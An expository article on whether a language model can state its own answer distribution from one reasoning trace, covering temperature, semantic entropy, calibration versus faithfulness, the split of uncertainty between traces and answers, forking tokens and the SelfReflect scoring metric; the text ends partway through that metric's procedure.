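# Whether a language model can report its answer distribution from a single reasoning trace

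## What an answer distribution is and what it means to report it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. Two runs on the same question can therefore end in different answers. The model's answer distribution for a question is the set of probabilities of its possible answers. A single run gives one draw from this distribution and reveals little about the rest, unless the model can describe the rest in the same run. Experiments can test whether models are able to do this.

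### From tokens to answers

*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who was the first prime minister of Australia?" as an illustration. The correct answer is Edmund Barton. Suppose a model has written "The first prime minister was" and now assigns probabilities of 0.7 to Barton, 0.2 to Deakin and 0.1 to Fisher as the next token (the numbers are invented, and each surname counts as one token).

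The user can sharpen or flatten these probabilities with a setting called temperature. The network produces a raw score z for each token, and the sampling program converts the scores into probabilities by

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at T = 2 about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. As T approaches zero, the most probable token takes all the probability. Always taking that token gives the greedy answer, here Barton.

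A model has an answer distribution only for a given prompt and temperature, and experimenters choose different temperatures. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled at temperature 1 and took one extra generation at 0.1 as the model's best answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled Google's PaLM-540B at 0.7.

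Many models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. Most of the chance then lies in the trace: one early token sends the reasoning down a different path, and the answer follows from the path. Write q for the question, r for a trace and a for an answer. The answer distribution is

p(a|q) = Σᵣ p(r|q) · p(a|q, r),

the probability of reaching answer a by any trace at all. There are far too many possible traces for anyone to carry out this sum. The practical method is to run the model n times, discard the traces and count the answers.

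When a model reasons before answering, its greedy answer can differ from its most frequent one, because greedy decoding follows only one of the possible reasoning paths. Wang and colleagues give an example from PaLM-540B. The question was whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. The greedy trace included the claim that it is and ended with the answer yes. Two sampled traces mentioned Albany, New York, and ended with the answer no.

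An answer distribution depends on a rule for grouping answers as well as on a temperature. "Barton", "It was Edmund Barton" and "Edmund Barton was the first" are different strings with the same content, so p(a|q) should add their probabilities together. Farquhar and colleagues group two answers when each entails the other in the context of the question, and they use a language model to judge entailment. This rule is sometimes too strict. For a question about the launch of a television service, one sample gave the year 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The method counted these as two distinct answers and so flagged an uncertainty that most readers would not recognise. It could also separate "Barton" from an answer that added the date 1901.

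Now draw ten answers to the Australian question and group them. Say that Barton gets 7, Deakin 2 and Fisher 1. Two standard summaries follow. Self-consistency is the share of samples that agree with the most frequent answer, 7/10 = 0.7. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the groups are:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten identical answers would have an entropy of 0, and three equally frequent answers would have an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. Failing to group equivalent answers can make the entropy much too high. If ten samples gave the same answer in ten different wordings, the entropy over strings would be ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

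Both numbers are estimates. If seven of ten draws give Barton, the 95% confidence interval for its true probability runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so ten draws are too few to show that a model is wrong to report 60% or 80%.

### What a report could contain

Here are three outputs that the model might give to a user, in the manner of a comparison that Kirchhof and colleagues draw up for a question about France:

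- a greedy answer: "The first prime minister of Australia was Edmund Barton."
- an answer with verbalised confidence, that is, a probability or hedge stated in words: "The first prime minister of Australia was Edmund Barton. I am 70% confident."
- a full report: "I am about 70% sure that it was Edmund Barton, but it could also have been Alfred Deakin (about 20%) or, less likely, Andrew Fisher (about 10%)."

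The greedy answer gives no information about the spread. The stated 70% shows that there is a spread but not its shape, since the other 30% might be on one alternative or split among thirty. The semantic entropy of 0.80 nats gives a little information about the shape but doesn't identify any answers. A user would need the full report to know which alternatives to check.

A model can write the full report with or without seeing sampled answers. In sample-and-summarise, someone draws ten answers, pastes them into the model's context and asks for a summary, so the model only has to condense them. In a single-generation report, the model sees the question, may reason about it, and must then state the 70, the 20 and the 10 without having seen any other run. *SelfReflect* compares the two procedures directly.

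### Agreement with the samples and agreement with the truth

"I am 70% confident" can mean that 70% of the model's answers would be Barton, or that Barton has a 70% chance of being correct. Testing these two claims requires different data.

A report is faithful if it agrees with the model's own answer distribution. Under the behavioural reading in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), a faithful model that expresses confidence would probably give the same answer again, and one that expresses doubt would probably give a conflicting one. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scores faithfulness as one minus the gap between how decisive the words are and how confident the model is by some internal measure. If that measure is the share of samples that give the stated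 answer, and the share for Barton is 0.7, then the unhedged statement "It was Barton" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.7, whether or not Barton is the correct answer.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the rate at which its answers are correct. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) formally defines a model as calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of the answers to which it assigns probability p are true.

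A report can be faithful but poorly calibrated. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Sydney in 90% of samples and reports "Sydney, 90%". The report is faithful because it matches the samples exactly, but it is a bad claim about the world because the capital is Canberra. Over a hundred questions of this kind, the model would state 90% every time and never be right. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and hold that only more knowledge can remove them. If the model still answered Sydney in 90% of samples but had learned to say "20%" on questions of this type, it would be better calibrated but much less faithful.

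A model can also be calibrated without being faithful. If it reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are unfaithful on questions where much more or much less than 60% of its samples agree. Lin and colleagues also noted that a model could become well calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without conveying anything about its own state.

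In much of the literature, the wording of the prompt determines which quantity the model is asked to report. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) added a note to every prompt telling the model that confidence means how likely it thinks its answer is to be true. A model that follows this instruction need not report a confidence that matches its sample frequencies, and may have good reason to report a different one.

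Three scores recur in the experiments, and all of them concern correctness.

Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages those gaps, weighted by bin size. The hundred Sydney-type answers would have an error of 0.9, close to the worst possible. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports gaps in a real forecasting model, whose answers were correct 70% of the time at a stated confidence of 0.93 and only 44% of the time at 0.75.

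The Brier score is the mean of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer at 50% confidence contributes 0.25, and a wrong one at 90% contributes 0.81. Miscalibration raises the score, and a model can lower it by moving its confidence away from the average when it has grounds to.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means the scores separate correct from incorrect answers no better than guessing, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an AUROC of 0.5, even though its calibration error is zero. A model that is also right 60% of the time but reports 99% when right and 98% when wrong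 has an AUROC of 1 and a calibration error of about 0.39. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Withholding enough doubtful answers to reduce the error rate to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct ones.

None of the three scores requires a second sample from the model. An experiment that reports only these scores can show that stated confidence is useful without showing whether it describes the answer distribution.

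### Where the standard measures come from

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency to get better answers. They sampled 40 reasoning traces per question and took a majority vote, which raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. They also found that the share of samples that gave the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and suggested using that share to estimate uncertainty.

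Verbalised confidence began as a trained skill. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, as a number or a word, after answering arithmetic questions. The training label was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so the target was correctness rather than sample frequencies. After training on addition and subtraction only, the model reached a Brier score of 0.22 on questions with several right answers, compared with 0.34 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant guess.

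Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, prompted chat models for a probability without training them to give one. They compared the stated probabilities with the share of the most common answer among ten samples. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, the stated confidence was better calibrated, with an error of 0.068 against 0.140 for the sample share. If the model had been reporting its own sample frequencies, the two errors should have been about equal, so the gap suggests that the stated confidence was not a faithful report of those frequencies. On science questions, however, Claude 1's stated confidence was less well calibrated than its sample share, with an error of 0.265 against 0.216. Xiong and colleagues then tested five models of that period, up to GPT-4, and found that the stated values clustered between 80% and 100%, mostly in multiples of five, with accuracy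 well below them.

Farquhar and colleagues' version of semantic entropy is meant to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. In one of their examples, a model given identical instructions names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over ungrouped strings. It does not detect errors like the Sydney case, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that is consistently wrong has low entropy. The method also needs many generations per question, ten in their main experiments, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) treats this requirement as the main obstacle to using it. Getting the same information from one generation would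 remove that obstacle.

### A stored belief, or alternatives that the model must generate

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, describe two possible sources of a model's stated confidence. In the first, the network holds an internal quantity that tracks its uncertainty, and the model can express this quantity in words. In the second, the model has no reliable internal quantity to report and can estimate its uncertainty only by generating alternative answers, much as an experimenter does by sampling. The word "belief" should not be read too literally in this debate. Kirchhof and colleagues use such language to mean only the answers that a model could give if sampled repeatedly.

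The accounts predict different things about Barton. If the model reads a stored belief, it should be able to report "70% Barton, 20% Deakin, 10% Fisher" without reasoning, and the report should be roughly the same whichever name it drew first. If it depends on generating alternatives, the confidence attached to an answer given without reasoning should be nearly worthless, and it should improve as the trace considers Deakin and Fisher. A second model that saw only the trace should then arrive at much the same confidence. Podolak and Verma mention a known symptom that is hard to reconcile with a faithful readout. A model may give answer A with 100% confidence in one sample and answer B with 95% in the next, and no single distribution can assign both probabilities.

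Yona and colleagues argue that faithful reporting is feasible in principle, since it depends only on the model's internal states and does not require knowing what is true. This seems right but incomplete. A network's weights fix its answer distribution just as the rules of a card game fix the odds of winning, but someone who knows the rules may still have to play many hands to learn the odds. When the answer depends on a long trace, the network may not contain the answer frequencies in any form it could read in one pass.

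There is also a possibility between these two accounts, in which a network holds a usable signal of its uncertainty but doesn't express it in words. Farquhar and colleagues suggest this might be so when they write that models "don't know they know what they don't know". An outside instrument could then recover the signal from a single generation even though the model's own report missed it, and training might connect the report to the signal. If it did, an accurate report would still not show whether the model was introspecting.

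## How much one reasoning trace can say about the others

A model that reasons before it answers may write a different trace on each run, and it may also give different answers after the same trace. If most of the variation in its answers comes from differences between traces, the answer probabilities at the end of any one trace reflect little of that variation. A model that relies on those probabilities can be confident but wrong about its own answer distribution.

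### Splitting the uncertainty

Because every run has exactly one trace, the answer distribution is the sum over traces already given,

p(a|q) = Σᵣ p(r|q) · p(a|q, r).

In other words, it is an average of the distributions that follow the individual traces, weighted by how often the model writes each trace.

Entropy splits in a matching way. Write A for the answer and R for the trace when both are random. For any particular a and r,

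−log p(a|q) = −log p(a|q, r) + log [p(a|q, r) / p(a|q)].

Averaging both sides over all the runs the model could produce gives

H(A|q) = H(A|q, R) + I(A; R|q).

Here H(A|q) is the entropy of the answer distribution, and H(A|q, R), the within-trace entropy, is the average entropy that remains once a trace is complete. The mutual information I(A; R|q), which is never negative, is how much seeing the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer on average.

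Take the Albany question again, where "no" is the correct answer, and suppose that 70% of a model's traces lead to "no" and 30% to "yes", each with probability 0.99. (The numbers are invented.) The overall probability of "no" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696. In bits, which use logarithms to base 2, the entropy of the answer distribution is

−(0.696 log₂ 0.696 + 0.304 log₂ 0.304) ≈ 0.89.

Once the model has written its trace, the entropy is only

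−(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.08.

The other 0.81 bits, about 91% of the total, concern which kind of trace the model happened to write.

If the model finishes a trace and then reports the probability of the answer it is about to give, it reports "no, 99%" in about 70% of runs and "yes, 99%" in about 30%. Each report is accurate for its own trace, but neither describes the overall split between "no" and "yes". Averaging the reported probabilities of "no" would recover the overall probability of 0.696, but that takes many runs. The near-certainty about conflicting answers in different samples that Podolak and Verma describe could arise in this way. The model would be reporting a real internal quantity each time, but that quantity would be specific to the trace.

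In the opposite case, every trace ends with "no" at 0.7 and "yes" at 0.3. The total entropy is then about 0.88 bits, all of it within the trace, and the mutual information is zero, so the probabilities at the end of any single trace give the whole answer distribution. Where real models fall between these extremes has to be measured.

### What an observer learns from one answer

Suppose an outside observer treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for θ, the share of runs in which the model answers "no". After one run ends in "no", multiplying the flat prior by the likelihood θ and normalizing gives the posterior density 2θ, which has a mean of 2/3. The probability that θ lies below x is now x², so the central 90% interval runs from √0.05 ≈ 0.22 to √0.95 ≈ 0.97. The standard deviation of θ falls only from 0.29 to 0.24.

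After 20 independent runs with 14 answers of "no", the same observer's estimate of the probability of "no" would have a mean of 0.68, a 90% interval from about 0.51 to 0.83, and a standard deviation of about 0.10. The mean after a single run is almost the same, 2/3, but that is a coincidence of the example. After one run of any question, the observer assigns 2/3 to whatever answer came up, so if a run of the Albany question ended in "yes", the observer would assign 2/3 to "yes".

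The flat prior matters because an observer who had watched the model on a thousand similar questions might know that its answers to the same question usually agree 95% of the time, and could give a narrower estimate after one draw. This knowledge would improve the observer's guesses on average, but it would not help much to identify the questions on which the model splits 70 to 30, unless something in the question or the trace distinguished them.

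### Why the model is not in the observer's position

The model's weights and the prompt already fix its answer distribution, so the model lacks only the result of a computation, whereas the observer lacks information about the model. The computation is easy when the answer is a single token with no trace before it, because one pass through the network produces the probabilities. With a trace of 100 tokens and two plausible options for each, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ traces, or about 10³⁰. A network need not go through them all to get a usable estimate, just as a chess player can judge a position without playing out every continuation. Training might produce such a shortcut, and the entropy formula doesn't rule it out.

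A trace can also contain more than one candidate. The model might write that Albany, New York, is a rival, or attempt the question several times in a row and count the results. But attempts in one context are not independent, since each is conditional on the text of the earlier ones. If n attempts have a correlation of ρ between every pair, their average is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent draws. Ten attempts with ρ = 0.5 are worth about 1.8 draws, and with ρ = 0.9 about 1.1.

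Asking for a report also changes the prompt from the question alone, q, to q′, which adds a request for percentages. The traces then follow p(r|q′) instead of p(r|q). They may survey candidates that the model would never mention if asked only the question, and their final answers may have different frequencies. This could help the model by directing its reasoning at the alternatives. But even a perfect summary of the candidates in the reporting trace could be unfaithful, because the report should match the answer distribution for q. To test the report, an experimenter has to draw the comparison samples with q alone.

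### How far the answer depends on the trace

If a model settled its answer before reasoning and the trace had no effect on it, replacing the trace would change little. Sullivan and Koller (2026) tested this in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, as a check within a study of why reasoning traces become hard to read. They trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using worked solutions in some runs and reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers in others. They then took 128 traces with their answers and measured the probability of each answer both after the model's own trace and after five traces of similar length that the model had written for other problems.

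The swap lowered the probability of the original answer in every model. The average drop was roughly 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen, depending on the training run. Llama's averages ranged from about 0.30 to 0.77 and Gemma's from 0.05 to 0.72. In a companion test, Sullivan and Koller cut the traces short. The final answer became more probable as more of the trace was present, except in one group of Gemma checkpoints.

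So the answer follows the text of the trace, at least in most of these models. A large mutual information also requires that traces for the same problem often lead to different answers. The test does not measure how often they do, because the swapped traces contained the numbers of other problems. If all of a model's own traces for a problem reached the same number, its answer entropy would be zero, even if it failed to give that number after a swapped trace.

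Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied how confidence changes during reasoning in models that answer questions about images. They tested Gemma, InternVL and Qwen models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, with and without reasoning. They mainly examined the probability of the answer's tokens, which after a trace is p(a|q, r). On MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's probability for its eventual answer rose during the trace at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Welch and colleagues attribute this to implicit answer conditioning, in which the reasoning converges on a conclusion that makes the final tokens easy to predict.

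To test whether stating the answer in a reasoning trace makes the model's confidence less informative, researchers masked every mention of the predicted answer in traces for 3,900 questions from OK-VQA, a set about everyday images. They then recomputed the probability of the same answer. They scored these probabilities by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if the confidence score ranks all the right answers above the wrong ones and 0 if it does no better than chance. The ratio was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Masking the answer raised it to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, masking the answer raised the ratio only from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. Explicit mentions seem to account for most of the drop in the ratio when the answer is a word or two. In mathematics, the steps of a calculation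 can probably determine the answer without stating it.

In a small experiment from the same study, Welch and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reason about and answer 200 MathVista questions, then do so again several times with all the earlier text still in context. The log-probability of the answer tokens was clearly below zero in the first round and close to zero (a probability close to 1) after one more round, but the model did not become more accurate. In the formula for correlated attempts, ρ was close to its maximum, so the later attempts added almost nothing to the first. However, the researchers prompted the model for more reasoning on the same question. Prompting it for other answers it might have given could produce more varied attempts.

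Welch and colleagues also drew ten responses per question and computed two scores from them. The first averages −log p over the sampled answers, each conditional on its own trace, so with reasoning it estimates within-trace entropy. The second, self-consistency, compares the answers across traces. The table gives the rejection ratios for a Qwen model without reasoning and for a version trained to reason.

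| Benchmark | Score | No reasoning | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | entropy from token probabilities | 0.440 | 0.036 |
| MathVista | self-consistency | 0.345 | 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level questions) | entropy from token probabilities | 0.447 | 0.556 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level questions) | self-consistency | 0.107 | 0.455 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds of cat and dog) | entropy from token probabilities | 0.645 | −0.057 |
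| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds of cat and dog) | self-consistency | 0.525 | 0.223 |

On MathVista, a score computed within each trace separately was nearly useless, even with ten samples. Almost all the signal came from disagreement between traces, which no single trace contains. On the expert-level questions, however, the within-trace score was the better of the two. These figures support the entropy split only indirectly, because the rejection ratio concerns correctness. A direct test would estimate H(A|q, R) and I(A; R|q) for each question.

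### Where along the trace the answer changes

A trace may determine its answer gradually or at a single token. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed that some individual tokens, which they call forking tokens, strongly affect the outcome. They give the example of a question about the British head of state. If the model writes that the current year is 2021, it will answer Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, it will answer King Charles.

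Their procedure for finding such tokens in GPT-3.5 has three steps:

1. The model writes one response, the base path, and the experimenters record the probable alternatives at each token.
2. At each position, they insert each sufficiently probable token in turn and sample a batch of continuations from there.
3. A second language model extracts the final answer from each continuation, and the experimenters average the answers, weighted by their probabilities.

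The result is a distribution over final answers for every position in the base path. Each distribution is the same sum over traces, restricted to traces that begin with the base path up to that position. Bigelow and colleagues then measured how far the distribution had moved from its starting point and fitted a statistical model that allows sudden jumps. They concluded that a jump had occurred if at least one jump was more than nine times as probable as none.

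In many responses across seven tasks, the distribution over final answers jumped at a single token. In one question from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining several facts, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely answer until token 34. At that token, nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, a wrong answer. A report based on the probabilities after token 34 would give almost no weight to Robin Tunney. Some of these forking tokens were punctuation marks or spaces, where a reader of the trace would see no sign of a decision.

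Small batches of continuations can produce jumps by chance. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with much larger batches, using 100 multiple-choice questions and two models of 8 billion parameters. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token, and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at every sentence. At each position they took every next token with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 200 continuations at temperature 1. The experiment used 1.77 billion tokens in total.

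With this much data, the curves were flat or drifted slowly almost everywhere and changed sharply only at a few forks. The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly as independent sampling predicts, in proportion to 1/√S for S continuations, so quadrupling the sample halves the error. Much of the apparent jumpiness at low S was therefore noise. This weakens the earlier evidence that GPT-3.5 is chaotic, although the two papers tested different models. *Forking Fast* analyses the sharpest changes in 35 questions with a shift of more than 0.15 between neighbouring positions and 21 with a shift of more than 0.20, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Large forks seem to be common, but many questions don't have one.

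If a reasoning trace has only a few forks, or places where it might have gone another way, reporting the answer distribution from that one trace seems more feasible. A model could cover most of the variation if it could recognise those two or three forks, including any at spaces and commas, and briefly follow each alternative.

In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) study the whole sequence of answer distributions along a reasoning trace. For a trace of K tokens, they define pₖ(a) as the probability, given the first k tokens, that the model ends in answer a, summed over all possible continuations. The trajectory is p₀, p₁, …, p_K, where p₀ is the distribution before any reasoning, p(a|q).

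These distributions obey a constraint that follows from the definition:

pₖ(a) = Σ_w p(w | q, first k tokens) · pₖ₊₁(a | w),

where w runs over the possible next tokens. Averaged over what the model might write next, the distribution stays where it is, even though the token that the model actually writes can move it a long way. In the Albany example, the probability of "no" starts at 0.696 in every run and ends at 0.99 or 0.01. The answer distribution is the starting point of the trajectory, and a report written after the reasoning comes at the other end.

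Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimated trajectories of the answer distribution for sixteen open-weight models, from 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. They sampled one trace per question at temperature 0.7, stopped it every 16 tokens, and drew 16 continuations from each stopping point. A trace of 600 tokens, their maximum, has 39 stopping points and so requires 624 continuations. Only the 16 from the empty prefix are needed to estimate p(a|q), and the rest show how the distribution shifts from p(a|q) along the trace.

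One of their measures is the effective number of answers in contention, exp(H), where H is the entropy in nats. In the Albany example, it falls from about 1.85 to about 1.06. Other measures count how often the leading answer changes and record when one answer passes 80% and stays above it. Instruction-tuned models had fewer answers in contention than their base versions and committed earlier. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 left more answers in contention and delayed commitment. In some failures, which Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call escapes, the correct answer led at the start of the trace but not at the end. A faithful report would then have to favour an answer that was no longer leading in the trace.

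They also broke down the variation in each measure. For the effective number of answers, the standard deviation between traces of the same model on the same benchmark was 1.09, compared with 0.53 between models and 0.32 between benchmarks. Variation within one model and benchmark was the largest component for all seven measures. With only one trace per question, however, this component mixes differences between traces with differences between questions, so it doesn't prove that traces are the largest source of variation. Separating the two would require several traces for the same question. With 16 continuations, a true share of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11, so some of the changes in the leading answer are probably sampling noise of the kind that *Forking Fast* describes.

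### Confidence before reasoning and confidence after it

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's confidence estimates different quantities when stated before and after the reasoning trace. Experimenters have often treated this timing as a detail of the prompt. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so its confidence should be the chance that a response will be correct, averaged over all the responses it might write. After reasoning, it has a particular trace and answer, so its confidence should be the chance that this answer is correct.

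Suppose the model answers the Albany question ten times and correctly says "no" in seven. The target for its confidence before reasoning should be 0.7 in all ten runs, and the target after reasoning should be 1 in the seven correct runs and 0 in the other three. Finlay and colleagues use these two targets in training. A model that hit both perfectly would state different numbers before and after reasoning in every run. The numbers would still be consistent, because the ten later ones also average 0.7. Finlay and colleagues propose using the gap between the two numbers as a sign of how much the reasoning changed the model's uncertainty about a given question.

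Both of these quantities concern correctness. Agreement with the model's own samples has a similar pair. The probability of "no" is 0.696 over all traces and 0.99 at the end of a trace that has argued for it. But if someone asks after that trace how often the model would answer "no" in fresh runs, the right reply is still 0.696. The trace may provide evidence about the answer distribution, but writing it does not change that distribution.

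A statement of "99%" after reasoning is therefore unfaithful as a report of the answer distribution, although it accurately forecasts the next few tokens. It may also be justified as a level of confidence that the answer is true. If the model compared the populations of the two cities in its trace, 99% confidence may well be warranted, even though the model makes that comparison in only 70% of its runs.

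## How to score a report against the model's own samples

To show that a report is unfaithful, an experimenter needs fresh answers to the plain question and a measure of how much the report differs from them. For multiple-choice questions, the report and the sample frequencies are both lists of percentages, so a short formula can compare them. For free-text questions, the report is a sentence and the samples are fifty other sentences, so the experimenter first has to decide what counts as a match.

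### Multiple-choice questions

Suppose a model answers a question with four options fifty times and picks C 30 times, B 10 times, A 8 times and D twice. In a separate run, it reports 55% for C, 30% for B and 15% for A, and doesn't mention D. (The numbers are invented.) The total variation distance between sample frequencies p and reported probabilities r is half the sum of the absolute differences:

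½ Σₓ |p(x) − r(x)| = ½ (|0.60 − 0.55| + |0.20 − 0.30| + |0.16 − 0.15| + |0.04 − 0|) = 0.10.

A distance of 0 means an exact match, and 1 means the two lists have no option in common. Here, 10% of the reported probability would have to move to other options to match the samples. The distance also equals the report's largest error on any group of options, which here is the 10 extra percentage points on B.

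The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, averages log(p/r) over the samples. It would be infinite in this example, because D came up twice and the report gives it no probability. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues for total variation because it avoids this problem and is the same in both directions.

Sampling noise makes reports look worse than they are. If the model's true probabilities were exactly the reported 55, 30 and 15%, fifty samples would still give an average distance of about 0.07, and ten samples about 0.17. The 0.10 in the example is therefore weak evidence against the report. The bias can matter even with thousands of samples when there are many options. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick whole numbers, found that one model's exact distance from a uniform choice was 0.7075, but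 the estimate from 5,000 generations was 0.7280.

An experimenter also needs a rule for responses that fit none of the options. *Sample What You Say* (2026), a paper on training models to sample from distributions stated in the prompt, counts these responses as an extra outcome with a target probability of zero. The responses therefore increase the distance instead of being excluded.

Total variation treats all wrong options as equally wrong. If every sample gives the year 1901, a report of "1902, 100%" and a report of "1801, 100%" both have a distance of 1. The 1-Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, multiplies each piece of probability by how far it has to move, so the reports score 1 year and 100 years. It requires a ground distance, a rule for how far apart any two outcomes are. If the ground distance is 1 between every pair of different outcomes, the Wasserstein distance equals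 total variation. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance for numbers and a chi-square test, which needs no ground distance, for categories.

These distances measure faithfulness only when the reference is the model's own samples. *BehaviorBench* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to compare both stated and sampled distributions with the answers of human populations. For most of the general-purpose models, the stated distribution was closer to the human data than the sampled one. The two distributions must differ in those models, so a report can score well on this benchmark without being faithful.

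### Why free text is harder

One way to handle free text is to turn it into multiple choice. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) shows how this can understate the distance between distributions. In one experiment, the researchers looked up the probability that a model gave to the exact string of each answer in a reference list with known frequencies. A base model gave nearly zero to all of them, because it could word each answer in many other ways. The total variation distance was about 0.5 instead of 1, because the sum left out all the probability on strings outside the list. In a second experiment, they generated 100 answers per question, clustered them and normalised the cluster frequencies. The distance could now reach 1, and did for about 30% of questions, where none of the base model's answers matched the reference.

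Clustering groups the samples, but someone still has to convert a report such as "most likely Barton, but it could also have been Deakin" into numbers. Clustering also discards any detail that doesn't distinguish one candidate answer from another. If most of the samples add that Barton took office in 1901, a report without the date omits part of the model's usual answer.

In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) proposed a metric called SelfReflect that compares the report with the samples without converting either into a list of options. Their 2026 paper, *SelfReflect*, tests the same metric on more questions.

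### What an ideal summary preserves

The metric is based on a statistical idea called predictive sufficiency. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin ten times and wants to predict the next toss. The number of heads is a predictively sufficient summary of the ten tosses because it is as useful for the prediction as the full sequence. Once the number of heads is known, the order of the tosses adds no information about the coin.

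Now replace the tosses with N sampled answers, A₁ to A_N, and the next toss with a further answer B from the same model. Let S be a summary of the N answers. Kirchhof and colleagues call the summary ideal if

I(A₁, …, A_N; B) = I(S; B),

where I is mutual information, as in the split between traces and answers. A summary computed from the samples can't carry more information about B than they do, and an ideal one carries just as much. More precisely, since S depends only on the samples,

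I(A₁, …, A_N; B) = I(S; B) + I(A₁, …, A_N; B | S).

The last term measures how much the samples could still improve the predictions of a reader who has seen the summary. It is zero exactly when p(B | A₁, …, A_N) = p(B | S), meaning the summary and the samples lead to the same predictions. A summary that leaves out Deakin fails this test because it makes answers with his name seem too unlikely. A summary that adds a candidate the model never gives also fails.

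This argument assumes that the summary comes from the samples, as it does in sample-and-summarise. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that the link to sufficiency no longer holds for a single-generation report, but the metric can still compare predictions from the report with predictions from the samples. That seems to be the right comparison, since the aim is to give a user what fifty samples would have given.

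### From whole answers to missing words

Nobody can list every possible answer B and compare its probability under the two contexts, so Kirchhof and colleagues hide one word of B at a time and compare the predictions of that word under each context. They prove that the two contexts give the same distribution over whole answers if and only if they give the same distribution for every hidden word, given any choice of the other words.

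In one direction the proof is short. If the probabilities of whole answers agree, so do the probabilities of the answers with one word left open, and dividing the first by the second gives the probability of the missing word. For the other direction, the proof changes one answer into another a word at a time. With answers of two words, it uses

p(Edmund Barton) / p(Alfred Deakin) = [p(Edmund | _ Barton) / p(Alfred | _ Barton)] × [p(Barton | Alfred _) / p(Deakin | Alfred _)].

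Each term on the right is a prediction of one missing word. If these predictions are the same in both contexts, then so is the ratio on the left, and so is the ratio for every other pair of answers. Because the probabilities in each context add up to 1, equal ratios mean equal probabilities. The proof needs every string of words to have a probability above zero because one step goes through "Alfred Barton".

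The theorem covers only an exact match. We can't use it to tell how different two distributions over answers are when the predictions of missing words differ by, say, 0.09 on average. Experiments therefore have to show whether the metric is useful for imperfect reports.

### Computing the score

A second language model, the judge, makes the predictions. Kirchhof and colleagues use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. For each question, the procedure is as follows:

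1. Sample 50 answers from the model under test, and obtain the report to be scored.
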